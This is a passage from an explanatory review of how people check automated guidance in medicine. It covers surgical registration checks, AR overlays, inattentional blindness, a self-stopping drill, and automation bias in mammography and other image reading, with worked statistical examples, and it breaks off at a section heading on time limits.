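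The researchers then randomly assigned each volunteer to judge six more cases either back in the office or in the mock operating room. When a volunteer accepted a registration in the mock operating room, a robot arm holding a wire moved as if to insert a needle into a draped dummy. In the office, a message appeared on the screen instead. The researchers excluded three volunteers whose answers about their surroundings didn't fit their assigned group, leaving nine people in each group, with an average age of 24.

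The mock operating room changed how people felt and behaved. They rated the impact of their decisions at 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.00 in the office, and reported being more careful. Their reported workload also rose more from practice to test than in the office. They averaged 11.02 clicks in the program, where clicking showed the registration overlay, compared with 5.45 in the office. But accuracy was 0.73 in the mock operating room and 0.70 in the office, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.66), and confidence was about the same.

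So higher stakes doubled the visible effort without a detectable gain in accuracy. However, each person judged only six cases, so a single answer moved that person's score by 17 percentage points. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about 14 points worse in the mock operating room to about 20 points better. The study therefore cannot rule out a gain of 20 points, which would be very valuable in surgery.

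Average accuracy can also hide a shift between two kinds of mistake, accepting bad registrations and rejecting good ones. In the study, sensitivity was 0.70 in the mock operating room and 0.57 in the office, while specificity was 0.77 and 0.83, respectively. Sensitivity is the share of "positive" cases that people judge correctly, and specificity is the share of "negative" ones. The paper doesn't specify whether a positive case is a good registration or a bad one, so the higher sensitivity in the mock operating room could mean that people caught more errors there or that they accepted more good registrations.

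Signal detection theory offers a measure that avoids this problem:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and getting 69% of both kinds of case right gives a d′ of 1. d′ is the same whichever kind of case counts as positive. Calculated from the group averages, d′ is roughly 1.3 in the mock operating room and 1.1 in the office, so people in both places could tell good registrations from bad ones, but not well.

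This seems to conflict with the gaze study, where more looking went with better judgment, but the two studies counted different things. The gaze measure weighted looks at mismatched areas most heavily, while every click counted equally, wherever the person then looked. Someone who keeps calling up the overlay without knowing which part of the vertebra to compare may gain very little. More effort also cannot recover the depth information that a single X-ray lacks.

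Surgeons might do better than these volunteers because they know the anatomy. Cho and colleagues recommend testing experts, and they also suggest adding noise, teamwork and time pressure, which could all make the task harder. The same laboratory has tried giving the checker a second opinion from an AI system.

### Which misalignments people can see

An augmented-reality display lays computer graphics over the surgeon's view of the patient, which ought to make checking easier. If the software draws a tooth over the real one, the surgeon can see at a glance whether they line up. In *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions*, Condino, Cutolo and colleagues (2023) contrast this with the usual landmark check. They write that surgeons need to check at least three points, not all in a line, to detect a rotation around the target, but usually touch only one, once, right after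 registration.

The test of the visual check used images from a real operation on the upper jaw, in which the surgeon cuts through the bone along a planned line. A headset showed the surgeon this line on the patient. The software located the jaw from three markers on a splint fitted to the teeth, so the line would appear in the wrong place if the splint fitted badly.

The researchers took still images from the headset's camera and added virtual models of one of three landmarks: the front teeth, the edges of the gums, or the orthodontic brackets. They then shifted the models by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 mm along one axis, or rotated them by 5.5, 10.5 or 15.5 degrees around one axis. They chose the angles so that each rotation moved the edge of the model about as far as the corresponding shift.

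Thirty-six people each judged 114 of these images. Twenty-four were engineers or physicists, and 12 were doctors (maxillofacial surgeons, neurosurgeons and dentists). All participants first saw training examples of acceptable and unacceptable alignment. The researchers counted an image as bad if its error was in the 1.0 or 1.5 mm group, and as acceptable if the error was smaller.

The choice of landmark made a large difference. The median participant caught 79.2% of the bad alignments with the brackets, 75% with the gum edges and 60.4% with the teeth. But the median participant also accepted fewer of the good alignments with the brackets (57.1%) than with the teeth (64.3%). Condino and colleagues suggest that the solid model of a tooth covers the real tooth, which makes a mismatch harder to see and people more inclined to accept the alignment. An overlay that looks complete may therefore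 be harder to check than a thin outline.

Estimated roughly from the medians, d′ is about 1.0 for the brackets and 0.6 for the teeth, which suggests that the brackets helped people see better as well as making them more suspicious.

Errors in some directions were much harder to see than others. People often missed shifts toward or away from the camera, as one would expect from a flat image. The median detection rate reached 100% for rotations in the plane of the picture, but only 50% for rotations that tipped the teeth up or down. To rule out tipping errors, Condino and colleagues advise surgeons to feel whether the splint engages properly with the teeth, which gives them an independent reference. They also advise comparing landmarks from two perpendicular directions where possible.

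Participants with more experience of augmented reality did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that beginners can therefore use the method safely. The result could also mean that ordinary experience with headsets teaches people little about spotting misalignment, since few users learn afterward which overlays were wrong.

Unlike the test participants, surgeons can move their heads and look again from another angle, which should help them spot bad registrations. But 72 of the 114 test images (63%) were bad, and participants knew that their job was to find them. Bad registrations are much rarer in an operating room, so the prevalence effect would make surgeons more likely to miss them. The high rate of false alarms may also come partly from the strict definition, since rejecting an overlay with a 0.5 mm error counted as a mistake.

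### What an imperfect check achieves

Rates like these have consequences that are hard to guess without working them out. Let b be the share of registrations that are bad, s the share of bad ones that the checker catches, and a the share of good ones that the checker accepts. Then

bad share of accepted registrations = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)a]

good registrations rejected, as a share of all = (1 − b)(1 − a)

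Suppose that 5% of registrations are bad (b), and that the checker catches 65% of the bad ones (s) and accepts 80% of the good ones (a). These rates are assumptions within the range the experiments found. Out of 1,000 registrations, 50 are bad. The checker catches 32.5 of them on average and accepts the other 17.5. Of the 950 good ones, the checker accepts 760 and rejects 190. So 17.5 of the 777.5 accepted registrations, or about 2.3%, are bad, and the rejected good ones make up 19% of all registrations.

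The check has cut the rate of bad registrations by slightly more than half. If the team repeats every rejected registration until the checker accepts one, and each repeat has the same chance of being bad, the final rate is still 2.3%. The team then performs about 29 extra registrations per 100 patients. Frisk and colleagues estimated that a scan-based registration takes ten minutes, so the extra ones would take nearly five hours and add radiation from the scans. About three fewer patients in every 100 would have an operation with bad guidance. That could justify the extra time and radiation for screws in the neck, but may not where the surgeon can see the target directly.

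About six of every seven rejections in this example are false alarms, and that proportion rises as registrations improve. If only 1% of registrations are bad and the checker performs as before, there are about 30 false alarms for every error caught. A surgeon who keeps ordering new scans and finding that the old registration was fine has good reason to become more lenient, but being more lenient also means accepting more bad registrations.

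A stricter checker would instead reject too many good registrations. With the median rates for the brackets in the overlay test, the share of bad registrations among those accepted would fall from 2.3% to 1.9%, but the checker would needlessly reject 41% of all cases, more than any hospital would tolerate for long. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, such as a second X-ray from the side or a landmark touched near the target.

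### What people miss while following guidance

In all the studies so far, participants knew that the guidance might be wrong, and their only task was to judge it. A surgeon using an overlay is busy following it, and people often miss things in plain view when their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 32 surgeons and trainees. Each guided an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target inside a cadaver. The researchers randomly gave 17 the ordinary video and 15 an augmented view, which showed contours of the anatomy on the video. They also placed two things near the target without telling the participants, a loose screw and a critical complication, the kind of finding that should make a surgeon stop.

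None of the 15 people with the augmented view noticed the complication, and one noticed the screw. Of the 17 people with ordinary video, 7 noticed the complication and 7 noticed the screw. The groups are small, and 0 of 15 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about one in five. But 12 of the 17 people with ordinary video noticed at least one of the two objects, compared with 1 of the 15 with the augmented view, and that difference is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

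The people with the augmented view were also more accurate, with a median distance from the target of 2.10 mm, against 4.13 mm with ordinary video. A hospital that tested the two displays only on accuracy would choose the overlay without discovering its drawback.

People watching ordinary video also often missed the surprises. Of the 17, 7 saw the complication, 7 saw the screw and 12 saw at least one, so only 2 saw both, although the two were close together. The task seems to have taken up much of the participants' attention and, for those who saw the contours, the contours seem to have taken up most of the rest.

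This result is relevant to verification because a surgeon would check the overlay against the anatomy on the video, which is an independent reference. The experiment measured the detection of surprises, not of misaligned contours, but someone who overlooks a screw beside the target is unlikely to notice that a contour has drifted 3 mm from the bone. This inference could be wrong, because a surgeon who is looking at the contour might notice that it no longer follows the bone. An experiment that shifted the overlay partway through the task would test this.

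Another experiment separated the effect of mental load from that of the overlay. Participants watched part of a video of a robotic kidney operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. Some also had to count the movements of the instruments. A swab was visible at the edge of the scene and a suture in the middle. When the researchers asked about them afterward, 74% of participants had missed the swab and 10% had missed the suture. Position evidently matters a great deal, which is a concern when guidance draws a surgeon's eye to one spot. However, the participants only watched, and someone holding the instruments may look around more or less than they did.

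Few studies have tested inattentional blindness directly in realistic medical settings, and much of that work concerns augmented reality or the reading of medical images. Simons, a co-author of a 2024 review of inattentional blindness in medicine, describes case reports of guidewires left inside patients and abnormalities missed on scans, which suggest that it contributes to medical errors. Marcus, Pratt and colleagues had already observed in *Comparative Effectiveness and Safety of Image Guidance Systems in Neurosurgery* (2015) that these systems had spread widely in brain surgery over the previous decade, while the evidence to support their use remained limited.

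### A drill that stops itself

An overlay leaves the surgeon to decide what to do, but a more automated system can take over part of that decision. In navigated control, someone marks the safe region on the scan before the operation. During the operation, a camera tracks the drill, and the computer switches the drill off when it reaches the edge of that region.

A team from Berlin and Leipzig tested such a drill on a simulated mastoidectomy. In this operation, the surgeon must remove as much infected bone as possible from behind the ear without hitting the facial nerve, the balance organ, the covering of the brain or the sigmoid sinus, a large vein. The team used an artificial skull with a replaceable block of bone, which had sensors that registered injuries to most of these structures. In the test blocks, the vein lay further forward than in the practice blocks, so participants could not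 simply repeat what they had learned.

The 14 participants were advanced medical students and recent graduates who had never performed the operation before the study. After two practice runs, each operated once with the stopping drill and once without it, half in each order. Three of the 14 injured the vein without the drill, and nobody injured anything with it. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because if the drill made no difference, all three injuries would still occur in the same condition one time in four.

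Measurements of the removed bone provide much stronger evidence. Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2012), in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses*, laser-scanned the blocks from this experiment and compared them with the one an experienced surgeon had picked as the best. Participants removed an average of 1,793 mm³ too much bone without the stopping function and 464 mm³ too much with it (p < 0.001). The comparison slightly favors the stopping drill because the best block came from that group and so counted as having no error, but one block in 14 can't explain a fourfold difference.

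The stopping drill also led people to leave more infected bone behind, an average of 688 mm³ compared with 449 mm³ without it (p = 0.02). In a patient, this could allow the infection to return. The researchers had not expected this result, because the system limits only how much bone the surgeon can remove.

The likely cause was wrong guidance. The drill stopped whenever the camera lost sight of it, as well as at the boundary, and participants had to look up from the microscope and read the navigation screen to tell which had happened. Luz and colleagues suspect that people sometimes mistook a false stop for the real boundary and stopped working on that part of the bone too early. If so, these were commission errors that a look at the screen could have prevented. A surgeon may also be slower to question an instruction to stop than an instruction to go on, because stopping seems cautious.

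Checking the stops took time and effort. Operations took 100 minutes with the stopping drill and 64 without it. Participants rated their workload at 13.5 out of 20 with the drill, compared with 9.3 without it, mainly because the drill frustrated them. They also pressed a pedal whenever they heard a sound, to measure how much attention they had to spare. They took 1,151 milliseconds to react with the stopping drill and 1,039 without it. Yet their heart rate rose less during operations with the stopping drill, perhaps because its protection made an injury less likely.

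The researchers also paused each operation to test situation awareness, meaning what people knew about their surroundings and their progress. On questions about the anatomy in front of them, participants got 1.0 of 3 right with the stopping drill and 1.64 without it. They were equally good at estimating how far the drill was from each structure, and two other measures showed no significant difference. The difference in anatomy scores was significant in a one-sided test, which counts evidence only in the predicted direction, but would not have been in the more usual two-sided test. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a protective machine makes people less aware of the anatomy. Interruptions could also have caused the difference, since people who keep looking up at a screen have less time to study the bone.

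A machine that prevents injuries could keep beginners from learning to avoid them, a concern Bainbridge raised about operators who never worked manually. To test this, the same team trained 21 medical students, 11 with the stopping drill and 10 without it. The researchers warned the students about false stops in advance. Each student then performed five practice operations, with feedback on each. Afterward, all the students operated without the system.

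By the final test, both groups were faster and better, and neither injured anything. The researchers found no significant effect of the training method on how much people learned. They suggest that the stopping drill may have worked like training wheels, showing beginners where the limits were while they could still see the bone for themselves. They add that trainees might be tempted to depend on the machine more in keyhole surgery, where the view is poorer.

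The study could easily have missed a harmful effect. Only three of the 21 students had injured anything before the training, so there was little room for either group to improve. Zero injuries among 11 people is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about one in four. The test of whether the groups differed in how much the quality of their finished operations improved gave a p-value just under 0.10, which is inconclusive. Five practice sessions also provide little evidence about surgeons who use such a system for years and then have to do without it.

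The boundary was in the right place in both experiments. If the registration had shifted, the drill could have kept running while it cut into the nerve. Participants who had learned to expect the machine to stop them might have been less ready to stop themselves, but the experiments did not test that. Some evidence suggests that surgeons don't try to cut right up to the boundary. In an earlier feasibility study that Luz and colleagues cite, surgeons using navigated control removed 34 to 40% less tissue than the marked region allowed. In a spinal study, surgeons left 2.08 to 2.66 mm of tissue above the planned surface. Such a margin gives some protection against a small registration error, although the surgeons may have left it for other reasons.

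The team later repeated the comparison with seven experienced surgeons. The stopping drill again reduced physical signs of effort, and it improved the quality of the result. It also made the operation less efficient and increased the surgeons' reported workload, so the main drawbacks were not limited to beginners. Seven surgeons are far too few to show whether the drill prevents rare injuries, or whether experts are better than students at recognizing a false stop.

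If the interruptions cause most of the trouble, a system that informs the surgeon about distance but never stops the drill should do better. In a further experiment, 18 surgeons performed the simulated operation with the stopping drill, with a less automated system that only informed them about distance, and with no guidance. The distance system brought the same benefits as the stopping drill, with less effect on operating time, workload and situation awareness. *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, a literature review by Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), finds a similar pattern. Both kinds of system improve safety, but those that only inform seem to save time and reduce workload, while those that intervene can increase them.

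That is a reason to prefer guidance that leaves the decision to the surgeon, but such guidance isn't harmless. The contours in Dixon and colleagues' experiment only gave information, and almost everyone who used them missed both surprises. A false stop at least interrupts the surgeon and gives them a reason to look at the navigation screen, whereas an overlay that holds their attention does not.

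## Reading experiments with wrong computer advice

Experiments on image reading can give working radiologists real patients' images in a task close to their usual one. The experimenters choose images for which a biopsy or years of follow-up has established the correct diagnosis. They make sure the software is wrong on some of them, either by picking cases it got wrong or by making up its output. Then they count how often the readers (the field's term for people who interpret medical images) make the same mistake.

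Some experiments compare cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, but the cases with wrong advice may be harder. A better design has readers judge the same cases with and without the software, because they also make mistakes alone. A few experiments record an unaided judgment just before showing the advice and count how often people abandon a correct answer.

### Twenty-seven radiologists and a simulated AI system

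In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify with the help of a supposed AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next, and the system suggested a category for each mammogram. According to the Radiological Society of North America's account, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, the system could also lay a heat map over the image, so the radiologists received a location as well as a category.

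The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. The suggestions for 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Group | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
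|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test using only correct suggestions would have shown little effect of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers and by 37 among the very experienced. The inexperienced readers were also more biased toward suggested categories that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the study's bias score, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

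Someone who copied all 40 suggestions would have got 28 right, or 70%. Weighting the table's figures by the number of right and wrong suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups did worse than the machine they were checking because they also rejected many right suggestions. The inexperienced readers rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and answered correctly on about 20% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. They may have rejected other wrong suggestions but chosen a different wrong category, but these figures are little evidence that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

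The very experienced group had only five people. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy when the computer's suggestion was wrong, calculated from the published spread, is about 34% to 57%. For the inexperienced readers it is 10% to 29%, so the difference between the groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A bigger problem is that the experiment had no unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have misclassified alone. They would surely have made some mistakes, since an answer counted as wrong even if it was only one category off. This also weakens the comparison between groups, because the very experienced readers may have resisted the system or may just have been better at classifying those 12 mammograms. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the study measured the response to simulated advice, so its figures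 don't transfer directly to a deployed product. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would also give its users many more chances to notice its errors than a good commercial one.

### Cancers the software did not mark

In a British trial of computer-aided detection, 50 readers interpreted 180 cases with and without R2 ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious places but did not classify them. The trial found no significant effect on average. The program missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few to show how such misses affect readers.

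For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases on which the program performed much worse. Half of the women had cancer. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the program's marks. The researchers told them to examine the films before looking at the marks. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests. This was so much lower than expected that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the marks.

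| Cancers | Recalled with the software | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |

Six experienced readers later examined the cancers knowing the answers. From their assessments, the researchers concluded that six of the tumors were probably invisible on the films. When those six were excluded, readers in the experiment recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

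The study had the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked, but the two groups of readers may have differed in other ways. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, and the rest were radiographers and breast clinicians. The readers with the software also recalled somewhat fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, a difference the marks are unlikely to have caused.

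The readers with the software may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. They recalled 10% of the healthy women, while the readers without it recalled 14%. If the second group had been equally strict, signal detection theory predicts that its sensitivity would have fallen from 68% to about 60%, which is roughly half of the difference between the groups. The other half is harder to explain this way. The gap in sensitivity was also much wider for unmarked cancers (25 points) than for correctly marked ones (9 points), as expected if the missing marks themselves lowered sensitivity.

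The readers seem not to have noticed how much worse the software performed on this set. It missed two-thirds of the cancers, up from about a third in the earlier sets. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterward, four thought the share of missed cancers was unchanged, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. This is the problem described earlier, in which people who miss a machine's errors judge its reliability by the few they catch.

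Newer software has not removed the problem. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening program, with a median of 14 years in the job, judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. The same readers judged the same cases both times, so a difference between groups cannot explain the fall.

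Surprisingly, the readers made fewer false alarms with the AI than without it on 14 healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The suspicion scores attached to the marks may be the reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose images carried three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall without the AI, and only two did so with it. The readers may have taken a low score as advice that the spot was probably harmless, and followed it.

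Another possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as observed. All the readers used the AI in the second round, so the experiment can't rule this out. Randomizing the order would have solved the problem.

### Whether experience protects readers

Several experiments support the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart, with the order balanced. Half of the scans had a false mark.

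Without the AI, the three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked places "certainly not" an aneurysm 19 times out of 30. With it, they did so seven times, and their recommendations for follow-up scans rose from nine to 21. The three most experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, a change that chance could explain. Each group had only three people, but the comparison uses the same readers and the same places with and without the AI, so it is stronger evidence than the table from Dratsch and colleagues.

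Training made a similar difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77.3% when it was right. Advanced residents did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

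A re-analysis of the British trial suggests nearly the opposite. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, measured each reader's skill without the software as

discriminating ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. They called a cancer difficult if many readers missed it without the software. For the 44 less skilled readers, the software raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, with a confidence interval from 3.4 to 25.7. The trial's average of no effect would then conceal a small benefit to many readers and a large harm to a few.

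This makes sense if the software mostly missed the same cancers that people find hard. Weak readers would have overlooked those cancers anyway, so a missing mark could mislead only readers good enough to find them alone.

However, the six best readers owed their rank partly to luck. People selected for unusually good results tend to do worse the next time, with or without software (regression to the mean). Povyakalo and colleagues thought this effect was small, because discriminating ability was only weakly related to sensitivity in their data. They also call the analysis exploratory, and chose the boundaries between groups after seeing the results.

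A much larger experiment, with 140 radiologists, 324 chest X-ray cases and real AI predictions for 15 kinds of finding, shows how regression to the mean can mislead. Weaker radiologists appeared to benefit more from the AI when the researchers measured each radiologist's skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for each measurement.

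The same experiment is the strongest evidence against using experience to predict who benefits from AI. Radiologists differed widely in how much the AI helped or hurt them, but years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict these differences, either separately or together. The effect did depend on the AI's accuracy. The researchers measured error as the distance between a stated probability and the true one on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average where it was off by less than 20 points, and increased their error by 16.8 points in the rare cases where it was off by more than 80.

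These results disagree less than they seem to, because Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice, while the chest X-ray experiment measured the net effect of advice that was usually right. Inexperienced readers may gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice, and the two effects can cancel out. Kim and colleagues found both effects in the same people. With the AI, their least experienced readers found all of the aneurysms, up from 69%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The fall was not statistically significant, but it fits how these readers responded to the false marks.

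Experience also seems to protect better against false marks than against missing ones. The most experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study ignored false marks. The experienced screeners in Taib and colleagues' study did too, on the whole, but they lost almost half of their sensitivity when the AI missed a cancer. Knowledge of anatomy and disease helps an expert dismiss a false mark, but it doesn't help with a missing one unless the expert's search reaches the tumor anyway. The advanced residents' success fits this explanation. They were not misled when the AI gave a low risk for a cancer, but they had already read a description of what was on the image. The explanation is an inference across studies, none of which randomly varied both the kind of error and the reader's experience.

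Individual habits may matter as much as experience. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with software that drew boxes around possible nodules, and then again without it. On images where the software drew no boxes, one reader missed ten of 12 nodules with the software on, but only four of the same 12 with it off. The other two did slightly better on those images with the software on. The reader who missed ten was also much the fastest, spending a median of about five seconds on images with a correct box, while the others spent 13 and 15.

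### Where readers look when software marks the image

Eye trackers can show whether marks draw readers away from the rest of the image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 12 breast radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI system. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. They counted a part of the breast as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a point where the radiologist's gaze rested.

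With the AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1% without it. Time spent looking at the tumor region rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds while total reading time hardly changed, so they shifted some of their viewing time there from the rest of the breast. They did not reach the tumor region detectably sooner, which suggests that experienced readers already find most suspicious areas quickly and that the AI mainly affects how long they look at them.

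The readers' accuracy also improved, with the area under the curve (the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one) rising from 0.93 to 0.97. Gommers and colleagues therefore describe the search as more efficient, which seems right for this set of cases. But the same shift in attention would be harmful if the cancer were in the part of the breast that the readers now looked at less, and an average over mostly correct advice cannot show how often that happens. The researchers noted that AI marks might raise concerns about automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

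Matsumoto and colleagues found instead that readers searched more widely with the boxes. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the readers reached it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they also read for 4.9 seconds longer and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Perhaps they had more time to look elsewhere because they didn't have to find the nodule themselves. But all three readers read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may just have worked faster the second time. Gommers and colleagues had four times as many readers, and their result deserves more weight, at least for mammograms.

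Taib and colleagues measured gaze when the software was wrong, which neither of these results covers. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort that left cancers undetected. Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026) and treats the gaze data as an explanation for the lost sensitivity.

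The data are too coarse for that. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. A small reduction in looking could have a large effect if it removed the looks that would have landed on the tumor, but the fixation rate covers the whole image, so it doesn't show where the missing looks would have gone. The set also contained only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to test whether readers generally look less when the software marks nothing.

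### Three explanations of a followed error

Suppose a radiologist reads a scan as healthy when it shows a cancer the software didn't mark. The radiologist may never have looked at the tumor because the software had marked nothing there. Or they may have seen it and let the software change their judgment, when they would have called it suspicious without the software. Or they may have been unsure and given the software's output the weight its record deserved. The result for the patient is the same in all three cases, but searching longer would help only in the first.

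Alberdi and colleagues raise all of these possibilities for their own results. Some readers may have stopped searching too early. Others may have seen the abnormality and taken the missing mark as reassurance that it was harmless, although the program was not designed to judge what readers had found. They concede that relying on missing marks could be rational. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked cases from healthy women, so the absence of marks was a fairly good sign of health. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers.

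A short calculation shows how much depends on that warning. Let q be the reader's own estimate of the chance that a suspicious spot is cancer, s the share of such cancers that the software marks, and u the share of harmless but suspicious-looking spots that it leaves unmarked. If the software leaves the spot unmarked, and its errors are independent of the reader's, then

odds of cancer = [q / (1 − q)] × [(1 − s) / u]

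Suppose q = 0.3, s = 0.9 and u = 0.5. A missing mark then lowers the chance of cancer from 30% to about 8%, so a reader who recalls women only when the chance exceeds 10% would be right not to recall this one. If the software actually marks only a third of such cancers, the chance after a missing mark is about 36%, and the reader should recall the woman. A reader who doesn't recall her may have looked as carefully and reasoned as well as in the first case, and been wrong only about how often the software marks such cancers.

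Assuming that the software and the reader make independent errors favors the software. Earlier work by Povyakalo and colleagues on the British trial suggested that the software tends to miss the same faint tumors that puzzle the reader. If so, when it leaves a doubtful spot unmarked, that is weaker evidence against a tumor than its overall accuracy implies.

Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy with right and wrong advice, but that comparison cannot separate these explanations. An eye tracker can help with the first. If the gaze never comes near the unmarked tumor, the reader didn't look. If it rests there for two seconds, the reader probably had the chance to see the tumor, although people can look straight at something without taking it in. This test requires measuring gaze on the tumor itself in cases where the software is wrong. Gommers and colleagues measured gaze on the tumor, but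 the advice was mostly correct. Taib and colleagues reported gaze results for wrong advice, but not for gaze on the tumor.

Another approach is to remove searching from the task. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave residents the relevant findings in writing, so the early-stage residents' mistakes were probably failures of judgment. These residents gave the AI's estimate a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4 when it was right, while advanced residents gave 1 and 5. The ratings suggest that many early-stage residents doubted the wrong estimates but weren't sure enough to overrule them.

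If readers record a judgment before the advice appears, researchers can distinguish persuasion from reasonable deference, particularly if readers also say how sure they are. In Aubreville (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) used a similar design with ten radiology residents, who changed their category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings after seeing the AI's output. Since everyone had already finished an unaided reading, these rates cannot include people who stopped searching because the software marked nothing. They probably understate the effect of marks that are visible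 from the start.

Kim and colleagues asked readers for a diagnosis and how certain they were of it. Most of the ratings that rose with a false mark had been "certainly not" an aneurysm without it, which looks more like persuasion than deference by someone in doubt. But the two readings were weeks apart, and readers are not perfectly consistent. In the British trial, 28% of decisions differed when the same reader saw the same case with and without the software, and some of those differences must have been due to chance. An experiment needs a second unaided reading to measure how often readers change their minds without advice. It also matters whether a reader who was certain had examined the place in question, since someone can confidently call a whole artery normal after a quick look.

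Two of Kim and colleagues' radiologists also said they would feel compelled to order further tests on a marked place, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences. In an experiment that records only the recommendation, following a false mark for this reason would look like automation bias. Experimenters could tell the two apart by asking readers separately what they believe and what they would do.

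Whether deference was reasonable depends on what the reader knew about the software. Experimenters could test whether readers use this knowledge by showing everyone the same marks, but telling some that the software misses one cancer in ten and others that it misses one in three. Sensible readers in the second group should trust the absence of a mark much less than those in the first. If both groups defer equally, they are not using the error rate, and better information about the software would do little to help them.

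## Experiments that limit the time for checking

A deadline can lead people to follow wrong advice more often, because they have less time to check it. It can also make their own judgment worse, so following the machine is more often the better choice. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary the time limit, control how often the advice is wrong and record what people would have answered alone.

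Only one of the experiments described in detail below tested medical experts, and those experts estimated a percentage rather than a position. The experiment with the most clearly spatial task used young volunteers and gave them all the same deadline. The evidence is therefore only indirectly relevant to a surgeon checking a registration or a doctor approving an AI-drawn outline of a tumor.

### Ten seconds per image

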